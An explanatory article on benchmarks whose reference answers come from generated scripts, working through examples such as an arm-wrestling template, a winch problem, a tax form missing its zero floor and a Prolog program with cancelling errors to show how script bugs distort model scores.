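# Executable scripts as answer keys for generated benchmark questions, and how their bugs distort scores

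## What an answer-computing script is and how it can fail

An AI benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring a model's responses. In mathematics and physics, scoring usually requires the right answer to each question. Benchmark builders traditionally got those answers from people, such as textbook authors or paid annotators. Many now write a program that generates new numbers for a question and computes the matching answer. One such program can supply thousands of questions, but if it contains a wrong formula, a model that solves a question correctly is marked wrong, and the same error affects other questions from that program.

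### A template with two placeholders

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, converted questions from existing benchmarks into generators of new ones, with a language model producing the first drafts. Their instructions to that model include a worked example about arm wrestling. Slightly reworded, and with shorter variable names, it consists of this question and this function body:

> John arm-wrestles {n} people and beats {p}% of them. How many people does he lose to?

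```
wins = p / 100 * n
losses = n - wins
return int(losses)
```

A *template* is the question with its two placeholders, plus the code that fills them and computes the answer. Setting n to 20 and p to 80 gives an *instance*, one concrete question. The three lines of code are the *oracle script*, which computes the answer the benchmark treats as correct. For this instance the script returns 4, which becomes the *reference answer* that the benchmark compares with a model's answer. The *comparator* is the code that decides whether the two match. For VarBench's arithmetic questions, the comparator uses a text pattern to extract a number from the model's response and compares that number with the reference answer.

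The example also gives a range for each placeholder. Both n and p may be any whole number from 1 to 100. Three instances from that range show how differently the same code can behave:

| n | p | Correct number of losses | Script returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 50 | none exists (3.5 people) | 3 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 44 |

With 7 opponents and a 50% win rate, the question has no sensible answer, and the `int` function hides this by discarding the fraction. With 100 opponents, the question is valid, but the script still gets the answer wrong. A computer stores 0.55 as a binary fraction that is slightly too large. Multiplying by 100 gives 55.00000000000001, the subtraction leaves 44.99999999999999, and `int` cuts that down to 44. A model that correctly answers 45 gets no credit (a *false rejection*), and a model that answers 44 gets full credit (a *false acceptance*). This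 is a *silent error* because the program finishes normally and prints no warning.

John can lose to a whole number of people only if n times p is a multiple of 100. Of the 10,000 pairs in the range, 520 meet that condition, so about 95% of the instances would involve a fraction of a person. The template was an illustration in a prompt, not a released question, and Qian and colleagues had people review the real ones. The reviewers changed about 60% of the proposed ranges and corrected 15% of the functions, which are high rates for grade-school arithmetic.

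### Why builders generate questions

The main reason to vary the numbers in benchmark questions is that models may have memorised the originals. GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, is widely available online, so its questions and answers may have been in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Memorising the original answer doesn't help a model once the numbers change.

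Generated questions also allow controlled variation. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates from GSM8K questions and drew 50 instances from each to produce 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Only names and numbers differed between versions, yet the small model Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best version than on its worst. A single fixed test cannot reveal that spread. The researchers could also make the questions harder or easier in steps by adding or removing clauses.

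Scripts also save people from working out the answers by hand for every new set of numbers. *SymPyBench*, by Imani, Moon and colleagues, offers 15,000 university-level physics problems, each with Python code that computes the reference answer for any choice of values. Hand arithmetic is also unreliable. While discussing one model's mistake, Qian and colleagues give 59 × 94 as 5586. The product is 5546, and their script computed the correct reference answer for the same question. They also found seven GSM8K test questions with faulty or disputable human-written answers. In one, two people each eat 4 apples a day, but the official solution gives their combined total as 5 a day.

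The apple mistake spoils one question, however. A wrong formula in one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' templates could spoil 50.

A faulty script could also mislead people interpreting the scores. When Qian and colleagues put new numbers into GSM8K questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, fell from 81.6% to 62.1%. They took such falls as a strong sign that models had trained on the original questions, but noted that some of the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Wrong reference answers would also lower the score, because correct responses would be marked wrong. Readers therefore need to know how accurate the scripts are before they treat a fall as evidence about the model.

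### The oracle problem

The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where a test oracle is a procedure for telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is that a tester can easily automate generating inputs for a program, but learns little from running them unless someone knows what the outputs should be. Determining the correct outputs is much harder, and often a person has to inspect the program's outputs one by one.

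A program's output is hardest to check when people wrote the program because they did not have the answers. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* describes a partial remedy that she called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second program, written separately, that takes the same input. If the two outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Matching outputs increase confidence that both are right, though two programmers can misread a specification in the same way.

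In a benchmark, the model takes the place of the program under test, and the oracle script and comparator together act as the test oracle. But the script is also a program, so it has an oracle problem of its own. Checking it requires knowing what it should return for 75 opponents and a 48% win rate. If the builders had worked out every such answer, they would not need the script. In practice, they know the answer for the original numbers and perhaps a few others, and they trust the code for the rest.

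Barr and colleagues define two properties, soundness and completeness, that separate the possible errors. Let D be an oracle that accepts or rejects a piece of behaviour a, and let G be an imaginary ground-truth oracle that always gives the right verdict. D is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, so D(a) implies G(a). It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, so G(a) implies D(a). For a benchmark, a is a question paired with a model's answer. A false acceptance breaks soundness and a false rejection breaks completeness. The arm-wrestling script makes both errors on a single instance, because it accepts the wrong answer, 44, and rejects the right one, 45.

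Barr and colleagues point out that nobody has G except in trivial cases, and that a practical oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay for people who teach testers, concludes that oracles are "heuristic devices", which are useful for reaching a decision but sometimes wrong. It calls the two errors the "miss" and the "false alarm".

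### Checkers and judges

Some benchmarks score responses with a *checker*, a program that tests the model's answer against the conditions of the problem, instead of computing an answer in advance. If the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 391, an oracle script would factor 391 and store 17 and 23. A checker would test whether the submitted numbers are whole, greater than 1, and multiply to 391, and it would work just as well if the problem had hundreds of solutions. Proof assistants, which verify each step of a formal proof, are also checkers. In its comparison with earlier benchmarks, *Physics* (2025) lists PutnamBench, which has 1,692 university-level problems, as using a proof assistant for grading. Checkers can still have bugs. If the author of this one forgets the condition "greater than 1", it will wrongly accept 1 and 391.

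An oracle script supplies one answer, and the comparator has to recognise other ways of writing it, which can take a lot of code. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a comparator for research-level physics that handles three kinds of answer. It compares exact numerical results to 12 significant digits by default. For formulas, it uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, to check whether two expressions are equivalent. For functions, it runs the model's code on test cases that physicists selected. Physicists also supplied CritPt's reference answers, so a benchmark can have an elaborate comparator without using an oracle script.

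A *judge* is a language model that reads the response and grades it. The grading prompt in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) gives the judge the problem's expert solution and the model's solution, and tells it to assign a grade from A to D. Work that is mathematically equivalent to the expert's gets an A, even if the terms appear in a different order. Judges can grade free-form reasoning that a comparator can't handle, but the grade depends on another model's reading of the work, and a judge that relies on a wrong expert solution can also be wrong. Some benchmarks combine methods. According to the comparison in *Physics*, SciBench and JEEBench use fixed rules, UGPhysics uses rules together with a model, and *Physics* uses a language-model judge for each answer.

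An error in an oracle script is easier to study than a judge's error, because ordinary code with fixed inputs normally produces the same error every time. Anyone with access to the code can look for the error, fix it and recompute the reference answers.

### What a correct script has to match

An oracle script can be incorrect even when its formula is correct, because the template's question wording, computation, and range of permitted values may not all describe the same problem.

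One VarBench template describes a robe that takes some number of bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The function correctly computes the total as one and a half times the blue fibre. However, the first proposed range for the blue fibre included every whole number from 1 to 100, and odd numbers give a fractional number of white bolts. Qian and colleagues judged that the wording called for whole bolts, so they restricted the range to even numbers and left the function unchanged.

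Another example from their prompt shows a range exposing a fault in the computation. James hires a horse-drawn carriage for several hours, some of them free. He pays a set price for the first paid hour and a multiple of that price for each later one. In the original question he has four hours with one free, the first paid hour costs $15 and the multiplier is 2. The function computes

cost = first price + first price × multiplier × (paid hours − 1)

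and returns $75, which is right: one hour at $15 and two at $30. The suggested ranges, however, let the free hours equal the total hours. Then James has no paid hours, the bracket becomes −1, and at the original prices the function returns −$15. The question still makes sense and its answer is zero. With total hours drawn evenly from 1 to 7 and free hours drawn evenly from 0 up to that total, about a quarter of all instances would have a negative reference answer. *Replay*, which means running the script again on the original values to see whether it reproduces the recorded answer, would find nothing wrong.

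*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for rewritten questions. The statement must be clear and complete, the problem must have a solution that respects basic real-world constraints, and the reference answer must be correct. A template can meet this standard for the numbers its author had in mind and fail it for others, so judging a template requires checking the range of values as well as the code.

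### Three failure modes and the checks for them

Zhou and colleagues ran their own implementation of VarBench and describe three kinds of failure in the candidates it produced. Their examples are drafts, some of which later validation would reject, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does in a finished benchmark. Elsewhere in the work, the researchers measure error rates and use machine-checked proofs to confirm answers.

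Some generated scripts do not run. They use undefined variables or apply an operation outside its domain, such as calling a real-valued square root function on a negative number. A *runtime check*, which tests that a script finishes without crashing, timing out or returning an undefined value, catches these errors, but only for the input values tried. A script that takes the square root of a − b will run for a = 9 and b = 5 but crash when the generator swaps them.

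Other programs run normally and return a wrong answer. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a later verification step exposed the fault by comparing the output with the expected answer. That comparison is part of a *solution-integrity check*, which tests whether the computed answer is complete, repeatable, and consistent with the known answer and the written solution steps. Repeatability alone is weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which models apply written rules, examines OpenExempt, a benchmark on legal exemptions for property. For one $8,200 car, the final reference allocation exceeded the maximum reported in another of the benchmark's reference files. When the auditors reran the valuation code, it reproduced the published values, including the inconsistent ones.

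The remaining failure is a flawed question. One candidate question in *RePro* says that a week has 8 days of 24 hours each and asks how many hours are in a week. A script would multiply correctly and return 192. A model that ignored the false premise and answered 168 would be marked wrong, arguably unfairly. A *constraint test* addresses this by rejecting an instance if the question or its answer breaks a condition that the problem presupposes. Mirzadeh and colleagues attach such conditions to their templates, often requiring that one number divide evenly into another so that the answer is whole. Someone has to think of each condition first, and people are most likely to omit the ones that every human reader takes for granted.

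The three checks catch different faults, but a script can pass all of them and still be wrong. Suppose a builder repairs the arm-wrestling template by requiring n times p to be a multiple of 100. That removes the 7 opponents and the fractional losses. The instance with 100 opponents and a 55% win rate meets the new condition, the code runs without errors, and replay on the original values still gives 4, but the reference answer is still the wrong 44. To find that error, someone has to work out the answer for those numbers in another way.

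## How scripts generate questions and compute their answers

Two projects from 2024 generated questions in bulk by having a language model draft both the templates and the code. Qian and colleagues built VarBench, and every model they tested did worse on GSM8K once the numbers changed. The small open model Zephyr 7B fell from 33.4% to 14.4%. In *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation*, Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 write 7,473 templates for grade-school word problems, which a program turned into 7,473,000 problems with answers, mainly for training. Zhang counted a problem as verified if its solution code ran without errors and produced a result, but a script with a wrong formula can also pass this check.

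Newer benchmarks apply the method to physics and engineering, where quantities have units and an answer may take several steps.

### From a textbook problem to a script

Imani and colleagues built SymPyBench from openly licensed problem sets for undergraduate physics. They extracted each problem with text-recognition software, then used a keyword search to remove problems that relied on a figure, a table or another question. They acknowledge that the search probably missed some of these.

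Next, a version of the language model Llama 3.2 turned each problem into a structured record with five parts: the question, the solution steps, the inputs, the outputs and any physical constants. The inputs and outputs have values and units. In one example, a fan starts from rest and reaches 320 revolutions per minute in 6.00 seconds, and the recorded output is an average angular acceleration of 5.58 rad/s². The exact result is closer to 5.585, so a comparison between the script's answer and the record has to allow for rounding. Every later stage uses this record, so if the model copies a number wrongly or garbles a solution step, the template and the script can contain the same mistake.

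A language model then replaced the numbers in each question and its written solution with placeholders, and wrote three rewordings of the question. In one rewording of the fan problem, "from rest" became "from a stationary position".

The model then wrote the oracle script from a prompt that specified the function's inputs, the values to return and the solution steps to follow. The script therefore translates the written solution into Python, so any physics errors in the solution are likely to carry over. About 88% of the scripts reproduced the recorded outputs on the original values, and Imani and colleagues kept only those.

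The pipeline makes each instance by drawing a new value for each input, typically within 20 to 50% of the original, and running the script. About 72% of the questions ask for free-form numerical answers. The rest are multiple choice, half with formulas as options and half with numbers. For questions with formula options, a language model writes the correct formula, and the pipeline checks that it agrees with the script on about 20 random sets of inputs. If the script were wrong, this check would reject the right formula and accept one with the same mistake.

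### The winch motor, worked through

One published SymPyBench template describes an electric winch that draws a current I at a voltage V. At full power it lifts a weight F through a distance d in a time t, at constant speed. The question asks for the power the motor consumes, the power that goes into lifting, and the motor's resistance. It tells the solver to assume that the difference between the two powers becomes heat in that resistance. The script uses three formulas:

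```
P_motor = I × V
P_lift  = F × d / t
R       = (P_motor − P_lift) / I²
```

The second is force times speed. The third follows from the rule that a current I heats a resistance R at a rate of I²R.

One instance has a current of 23.7 A, a voltage of 128 V, a weight of 4,200 N, a distance of 6.44 m and a time of 30.7 s. The calculation is:

- P_motor = 23.7 × 128 = 3,033.6 W
- P_lift = 4,200 × 6.44 / 30.7 = 881.0 W
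- R = (3,033.6 − 881.0) / 23.7² = 2,152.6 / 561.69 = 3.83 Ω

All three results match the published reference answers. The other published instances agree less well on the resistance:

| I (A) | V (V) | F (N) | d (m) | t (s) | R from the formulas (Ω) | R as published (Ω) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7 | 128 | 4,200 | 6.44 | 30.7 | 3.832 | 3.83 |
| 13.7 | 105 | 4,660 | 6.23 | 22.3 | 0.728 | 0.72 |
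| 17.4 | 114 | 4,760 | 7.63 | 19.2 | 0.304 | 0.31 |
| 16.0 | 126 | 3,460 | 10.2 | 25.6 | 2.490 | 2.48 |

The script has no rounding step, so these differences must have arisen elsewhere, perhaps when someone prepared the illustration. The stored dataset may not contain them. Cutting off digits instead of rounding would explain 0.72 and 2.48, but not 0.31. A solver could get 0.31 by rounding the lifting speed to 0.397 m/s too early, although the published lifting power, 1,891.6 W, shows no sign of such rounding. Rounding the speed changes the lifting power by only 0.1%, but the resistance depends on the small difference between the two powers, so it changes by 2%. If 0.31 were the reference answer, a comparator with a 1% tolerance would reject the more accurate 0.304.

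Some draws also make the lifting power larger than the electrical power, in which case the script returns a negative resistance.

The script uses Pint, a Python library that tracks units. Imani and colleagues write that Pint enforces consistent units across all numerical operations, but their winch script uses it only at the start, to convert the five inputs to amperes, volts, newtons, metres and seconds. The script then removes the units and computes with plain numbers. If the division by t were missing, the script would return an energy instead of the required power, and Pint would not detect the error.

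### Hand-written templates in EngTrace

For *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), engineering experts wrote all 150 templates by hand from standard textbooks and handbooks, a step for which SymPyBench used a language model. Each template is one program that draws the values, computes the answer, and writes the question and a step-by-step solution.

A template about two springs shows the difference from SymPyBench. A mass m hangs on two springs with stiffnesses k1 and k2, connected either in series (end to end) or in parallel (side by side). The question asks for the combined stiffness k and the natural frequency w, in radians per second. Shortened, the calculation is:

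```
layout = choice(["series", "parallel"])
if layout == "parallel":
    k = k1 + k2
else:
    k = k1 * k2 / (k1 + k2)
w = sqrt(k / m)
```

With a mass of 20 kg and stiffnesses of 12,000 and 6,000 N/m, the parallel layout has a combined stiffness of 18,000 N/m and a frequency of 30 rad/s. The series layout has a combined stiffness of 4,000 N/m and a frequency of 14.1 rad/s. The program uses the same value of `layout` to fill in the question and choose the formula, so it cannot print "series" and then compute the parallel case. In 92 of the 150 templates, changing the drawn values can change the solution steps as well as the numbers.

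Because the program computes every intermediate value, Gull and colleagues can also grade part of a model's working. They found that when the four lowest-scoring models got the final answer wrong, their responses still contained 46 to 59% of the intermediate values. Those responses would score zero on a benchmark that stores only final answers.

A script that computes the question, the written steps and the answer together keeps the steps consistent with the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that its author chose the right formula. For example, resistances in series add, whereas for springs in series the reciprocals of the stiffnesses add. If an author confused the two and swapped their branches in the script, the question, steps and answer would agree in every instance, but every answer would be wrong. Gull and colleagues therefore had three experts approve each template.

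The templates also choose their values differently. SymPyBench varies inputs by a percentage of their original values. That suits the winch, where any reasonable current can go with any reasonable voltage, but it would be risky for three elastic properties of the same metal, because any two determine the third. An EngTrace template picks a material from a table and uses the properties listed there for that material. Templates about queues keep the arrival rate below the service rate, because otherwise the queue would grow without limit and have no long-run average length.

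This care limits the size of the benchmark. EngTrace's evaluation set has 15 instances of each template, or 2,250 questions, compared with SymPyBench's 15,045.

### Formula libraries and simulators

The winch and spring scripts compute their answers with closed-form algebra, a fixed series of operations on the inputs. If the formula is right, little can go wrong apart from rounding, units, and inputs for which the formula does not hold.

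*Infinite Problem Generator* (Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar, 2026) stores formulas as small Python functions in a library to reduce the risk of using a wrong one. One such formula is v = u + at, for the speed of an accelerating object. A language model writes a new physics problem and selects the formulas, and the solution code may call only functions from the library. The researchers used this method to expand 165 textbook problems into 1,335, as training data rather than a benchmark. A person can check each function just once, but an error in one would affect every problem that calls it. The library also doesn't ensure that the selected formulas fit the problem or that the code returns the quantity the question asks for.

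Many engineering questions have no closed-form answer. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, generated 2,000 questions about electricity grids from templates and computed the reference answers by running programs in pandapower, a grid simulator. One question asks the solver to change a transformer, disconnect a line in a 200-node model of the Illinois grid, and report the lowest voltage. The reference answer is 0.9861 of the normal voltage. To find this voltage, a simulator typically starts from a guess and adjusts it until the equations for the whole network balance to within a small error.

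Here the builders assume that the simulator and the stored grid models are correct. They reject a question if the simulation does not converge or its result falls outside a plausible range, but these checks can miss a reference program that simulates the wrong scenario. For example, a program that disconnected line 53 instead of line 54 might produce an equally plausible voltage.

The models under test also write pandapower programs, and the comparator checks the numbers those programs return. If the simulator had a fault, the reference program and the model's program could both return the same wrong number. A "correct" answer in this benchmark means the answer a particular version of pandapower gives. That is reasonable for testing whether models can use pandapower, but it is weaker evidence about the physical grid.

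The comparator allows a relative error of 1% and an absolute error of 0.001, so 0.98 would pass in the Illinois example. Grid voltages normally vary by only a few percent, so a program that skipped one of the requested changes might still return a passing number. Wu and colleagues looked for such false acceptances in two workflows that help models write and repair their programs. Among answers that passed the numerical check under both workflows, an engineering review confirmed that the program had done the requested analysis in 88% of cases for one and 66% for the other.

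### Searching for every valid answer

Some puzzles have several correct answers, and a script that stores only one would reject the others. *BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with exhaustive search and constraint solvers, which are programs that look for values satisfying a list of conditions. The script finds all the valid answers for each instance, and the comparator accepts any of them. If an instance has no valid answer, the generator skips it. This combines an oracle script with a checker, because the puzzle's conditions define the set of reference answers.

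In the N-queens puzzle, one of the 44 tasks, a model must place N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that no queen attacks another. A 4-by-4 board has two solutions, and the model gets credit for either. A 3-by-3 board has none, so the generator would discard it.

Srivastava and colleagues claim that formal verification gives "zero false positives or negatives", but that can hold only relative to the conditions in the code. If the programmer required one queen in each row and each column but forgot the diagonals, a complete and repeatable search of the 4-by-4 board would find 24 arrangements, 22 of them wrong. An unnecessary extra condition would make the code reject correct answers. The verdict also depends on the code that extracts the answer from a model's response, which no search over puzzle solutions can verify.

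The benchmark's medium-difficulty tasks are number sequences, which are harder to handle this way. If a question gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and asks for the next term, doubling gives 32. But the same numbers are also the maximum number of regions in a circle when straight lines join 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on its edge, and the next term in that sequence is 31. A script can compute the next term for the rule its author had in mind, but it cannot list every rule a solver might reasonably infer, so the question has to state the rule or exclude the alternatives.

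### Paired functions and the claim of perfect synchronization

UltraLogic generates logic puzzles as training data. In *ULTRALOGIC*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each type of puzzle two Python functions. The `input` function draws the values that fill the puzzle's template, and the `solution` function takes the same values and returns the answer. The researchers write that sharing these values guarantees "a perfect synchronization" between problem and answer.

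The one task whose code they print in full is a puzzle about who is telling the truth. In their example, seven people each make a claim about the whole group:

| Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|
| Wright | exactly 6 are truthful |
| Turner | at least 6 are lying |
| Ross | at least 4 are lying |
| Torres | at least 3 are lying |
| Harris | exactly 3 are lying |
| Brooks | at least 2 are lying |
| Garcia | at least 1 is truthful |

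The code tries all 128 ways of labelling seven people as truthful or lying, and keeps a puzzle only if exactly one labelling fits. Here, Wright, Turner and Ross are lying and the other four are truthful. The largest puzzles have 20 speakers and 1,048,576 labellings. This search runs inside `input`, and the one-line `solution` function returns whatever it receives, so this task has no second calculation to check the first against.

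The search correctly solves the puzzle in the code, but the template may describe a different puzzle. The task has several English wordings, set in places such as a chat group, a company meeting and a school debate. The debate version uses the number of speakers as the number of debaters "on each side". With the example above, the question would describe seven debaters on each side, presumably 14 in all, but include statements from only seven.

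If the claims cover all 14 people, the answer is no longer unique. If Harris and all seven unheard debaters are lying, there are eight liars and six truthful people, so Wright's claim that exactly six are truthful is true, Harris's claim is false, and the other five are true as well. The intended answer still fits if the unheard debaters are all truthful. In total, four different lists of truthful speakers fit the seven statements. The template and the code both use the number 7, but they use it to count different things. A capable model would probably work out what the author meant, since the question ends by asking about the seven debaters, so this slip may cause few wrong answers.

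Sharing parameters also doesn't protect conditions that have no placeholder. In SymPyBench's fan problem, the average acceleration depends only on the final speed and the time because the fan starts from rest. That condition appears only in the wording. If a rewording dropped it, the question would have no definite answer, but the script would still return one.

Even the numbers in the question and the code can differ if the template changes them when printing. In Zhang's published example, a seller's second-month sales are some percentage of the first month's. The template prints the percentage as a whole number, while the solution code uses the unrounded ratio. With first-month sales of 600 and a ratio of 0.333, the question would show 33%, which gives a total of 798. The code would compute 799.8 and round it to 800. The numbers are therefore guaranteed to match only if the question shows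 each value exactly as the code uses it.

In addition to using shared parameters, Liu and colleagues have annotators review the functions and the wordings, then require a leading model to solve more than 90% of a sample of easy instances. These checks matter because, in their experiments, logic errors in the code or templates of just one to three task types out of 50 made training collapse. But a 90% threshold can miss a fault in a single wording. If a task has ten equally sampled wordings, and one misleads the model into failing half the questions that use it, the model can still score 95% and the task will pass.

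## Scripts that run but answer a different question

A script can finish normally and do its arithmetic correctly but still compute something other than what the question asks. The two are mismatched when the question's text does not support the script's answer, or when the script returns only one of several answers that the text supports equally well.

Suppose a shop sells notebooks at $3 each and takes $5 off any order above $20, and a template asks what n notebooks cost. For 10 notebooks the answer is $25. The code could go wrong in at least four ways:

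| Kind of mismatch | Code for orders above $20 | Result for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted rule | `3*n` | 30 |
| Wrong sign | `3*n + 5` | 35 |
| Convention missing from the text | `100*(3*n - 5)` | 2500 (cents) |
| Two errors that cancel | `2.5*n` | 25 |

All four versions run without errors. The last has the wrong price and no discount, but it returns the right answer for 10 notebooks. For 12, it returns $30 instead of $31. Published benchmarks contain all four kinds, usually hidden in much longer rules and code.

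### A tax form without its zero

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua et al., 2024) tests whether models can apply written rules for airline baggage, basketball trades and income tax. In each of the 300 tax problems, the model gets a randomly generated taxpayer profile and the text of the tax forms. Scripts translated from US tax rules compute the reference answers, which are positive if the taxpayer owes money and negative if the taxpayer is due a refund.

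On the main form, line 18 is the tax before credits, line 21 is the total of certain credits, and line 22 is the first minus the second. The instruction for line 22 adds: "If zero or less, enter -0-". These credits can therefore cancel the tax but cannot produce a refund. The script leaves out that last step. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai work through one affected case:

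| Step | Following the form | In the script |
|---|---|---|
| Line 18, tax before credits | 7,102 | 7,102 |
| Line 21, credits | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Line 22 | 0 | −1,090 |
| Other taxes minus payments | 703 | 703 |
| Final amount | 703 | −387 |

Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 answered that this taxpayer owed $703, and the comparator rejected the answer because the reference was a refund of $387.

With t for the tax on line 18, c for the credits, o for other taxes and p for payments, the two calculations are:

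- script: (t − c) + o − p
- form: max(0, t − c) + o − p

They agree whenever the credits are no larger than the tax. When Xiao and Cai reran all 300 cases with only the zero restored, 27 references changed: 3 of the 100 easiest problems, 11 of the middle 100 and 13 of the 100 hardest. A reviewer who checked ten references at random would have had about a 38% chance of missing every faulty one. Another program in the same release, which analyses answers rule by rule, does apply the zero.

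The same script also sets self-employment tax to zero when the base for that tax is below $400, a rule that the supplied forms lack. The script applies this rule in 21 of the 300 cases. One taxpayer in the benchmark has a business loss of $1,706. The forms give only the rates of 12.4% and 2.9%, so a literal reader could get a tax of −$261.02 where the script has zero. The threshold exists in US tax law, and a model might know it from training, but then the problem tests the model's memory of tax law as well as its ability to follow the supplied rules.

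### Two limits for one car

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about bankruptcy from templates and computes the answers from statutes that legal experts encoded by hand. Exemptions let a person who files for bankruptcy protect some property from creditors, up to a dollar limit for each category. One task is to find the "maximum protectable dollar value" of each asset under each exemption. A later task is to find the best allocation of exemptions across everything the debtor owns, and some versions supply the maximums from the earlier task as solved steps.

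The two tasks give inconsistent answers for the $8,200 car because one can call the same routine more times than the other. Each call applies an exemption once, and the federal limit for a vehicle is $4,450. The valuation task makes one call and reports $4,450 as the maximum. The allocation task can make a second call, because each spouse in a married couple may claim the exemption once. The second call covers the remaining $3,750, so the final answer protects the whole car. An allocation cannot exceed a true maximum, so the two figures cannot both be right. The same conflict affects 38 pairs of assets and exemptions in 33 of the 100 records in that part of the benchmark.

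This comparison doesn't show which figure is legally correct. The benchmark's own annotation supports the larger one, since it allows two claims with a combined limit of $8,900. But a couple's entitlement can depend on whether they file jointly, how they own the car and what state law requires. In Oregon, for example, joint debtors must choose to combine certain exemptions, so the limit doesn't double automatically. Xiao and Cai had no legal expert adjudicate the cases, and they don't certify either figure.

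An Arizona case shows that the "maximum" can't simply mean the maximum for one person. A couple owns a $48,900 Lincoln Navigator and a $930 jacket, and the state's limits are $15,000 per person for a vehicle and $500 per person for clothing. Counting one person would give at most $15,000 for the car and $500 for the jacket, while counting both would give $30,000 and $930. The reference answers are $15,000 and $930, which fit neither reading.

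The fault depends on the debtor's marital status. Xiao and Cai tested the routine on 300 valuation questions, looking at exemptions that limit how many items a person can claim. A second claim would have protected more property in 98 of the 148 asset–exemption pairs for married debtors, and in none of the 65 pairs for single debtors. The benchmark's easiest level has only single debtors, so testing the script only at that level would not have revealed the fault.

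To avoid disputed answers, Servantez and colleagues excluded exemptions that depend on vague standards such as "reasonably necessary". They described the resulting answers as objectively correct to a high degree of confidence. Excluding those exemptions reduces disagreement about what the statutes mean, but the code can still apply a clear limit once when it should apply it twice.

### Wrong signs and formulas

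Some of the clearest formula errors come from *SciCode* (2024), a benchmark of 80 coding problems that scientists adapted from scripts they used in their everyday research. A model writes a function, and the benchmark compares the function's output on test inputs with answers that reference code produced earlier. The reference answers therefore depend on code just as they do in template-based benchmarks, even though people wrote these problems individually.

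Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited SciCode's 65 test problems in *SciCode-Verified*. In one problem, the formula for how the coefficients describing a wave change when the coordinate axes rotate had −2 where +2 belonged. A rotation must preserve total length, and the matrix built with the wrong sign did not, so someone who knew that property could detect the error without first deriving the right formula. After the correction, the result matched the known coefficient to within 10⁻¹⁴.

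An error of this kind can also be in the question's text. Another SciCode problem concerns the weighted Jacobi method, which solves a set of equations by improving a guess step by step. For each unknown, the method computes an estimate e from the current values of the others, then mixes it with the old value x:

new x = (1 − ω) × x + ω × e

Each step should compute (1 − ω)x + ωe, where x is the current guess, e is the new estimate, and the weight ω controls how far the step moves. SciCode's instructions omitted the first term. For the single equation 2x = 4, e is always 2. With ω = 1, both versions give the solution, 2, in one step. With ω = 0.5 and a starting guess of 0, the correct method gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and keeps approaching 2, while the faulty formula gives 1 every time. Checking the instructions only at ω = 1 would therefore miss the omission.

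### Errors that cancel

Checking a script against a known answer can also miss two errors that offset each other. The best example comes from *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), which took tax cases and their answers from SARA, an earlier collection of hand-written problems. OpenAI's model o3 then wrote a reference program for each case in Prolog, a language in which a program states facts and rules and the computer searches for ways to derive an answer from them. These programs did not produce the benchmark's reference answers, which came from SARA.

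The researchers kept a program if it ran cleanly and its output matched the known answer. The model got a second attempt if the first failed, and human experts reviewed a random sample of an initial batch. SymPyBench similarly kept scripts that reproduced the recorded answers.

In one case from 2015, Alice is a taxpayer who supports her father, Bob. The law gives her a $2,000 exemption for herself and another $2,000 for each dependent, for a total of $4,000. The program also reaches $4,000, but it counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out. Two separate facts in the code each establish that Bob is a dependent, and the program adds $2,000 for each of them instead of once per person. It has no rule for the taxpayer's own exemption.

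When Xiao and Cai removed one of the duplicate facts, the total exemption fell to $2,000 and Alice's tax rose from $25,055.08 to $25,675.08. Fixing one of the errors made a correct output wrong, so a programmer who judged the repair by its output might well undo it.

The errors cancel only because Alice has exactly one dependent. If the program recorded every dependent in the same two ways, other families would get these totals:

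| Dependents | Correct exemption | Program's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $12,000 |

With d dependents, the correct total is 2,000 × (1 + d), but the program computes 2,000 × 2d. These are equal only when d = 1. A builder who turned this case into a template with a variable number of dependents would start from a script that passes replay but gives the wrong total for every other number of dependents.

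A match on one input is weak evidence about a program because many different programs would match. A one-line program that prints 25055 would also pass the tax comparison, since the scorer allows a one-dollar difference.

A yes-or-no question gives even less evidence. Another DeonticBench problem asks whether a couple with a taxable income of $42,876 owes $7,208 for 2017, and the correct answer is yes. The program should apply only the tax bracket for incomes between $36,900 and $89,150:

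5,535 + 0.28 × (42,876 − 36,900) = 7,208.28

But the program's rules for three of the brackets include the upper income limit and omit the lower one. The two higher brackets therefore also apply to this couple, so the program derives taxes of $5,820 and $964 as well as $7,208. The official check tests only whether the program can derive $7,208. If the question had proposed $5,820, the program would have accepted that too.

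Xiao and Cai found faults in 20 of the 618 reference programs they screened. In 13 of these, they found the fault by comparing the code with the policy or changing the inputs. None of the 20 shows that a published answer is wrong. The faults still matter to anyone who reuses the programs, and Dou and colleagues themselves used the collection to train a model to write Prolog.

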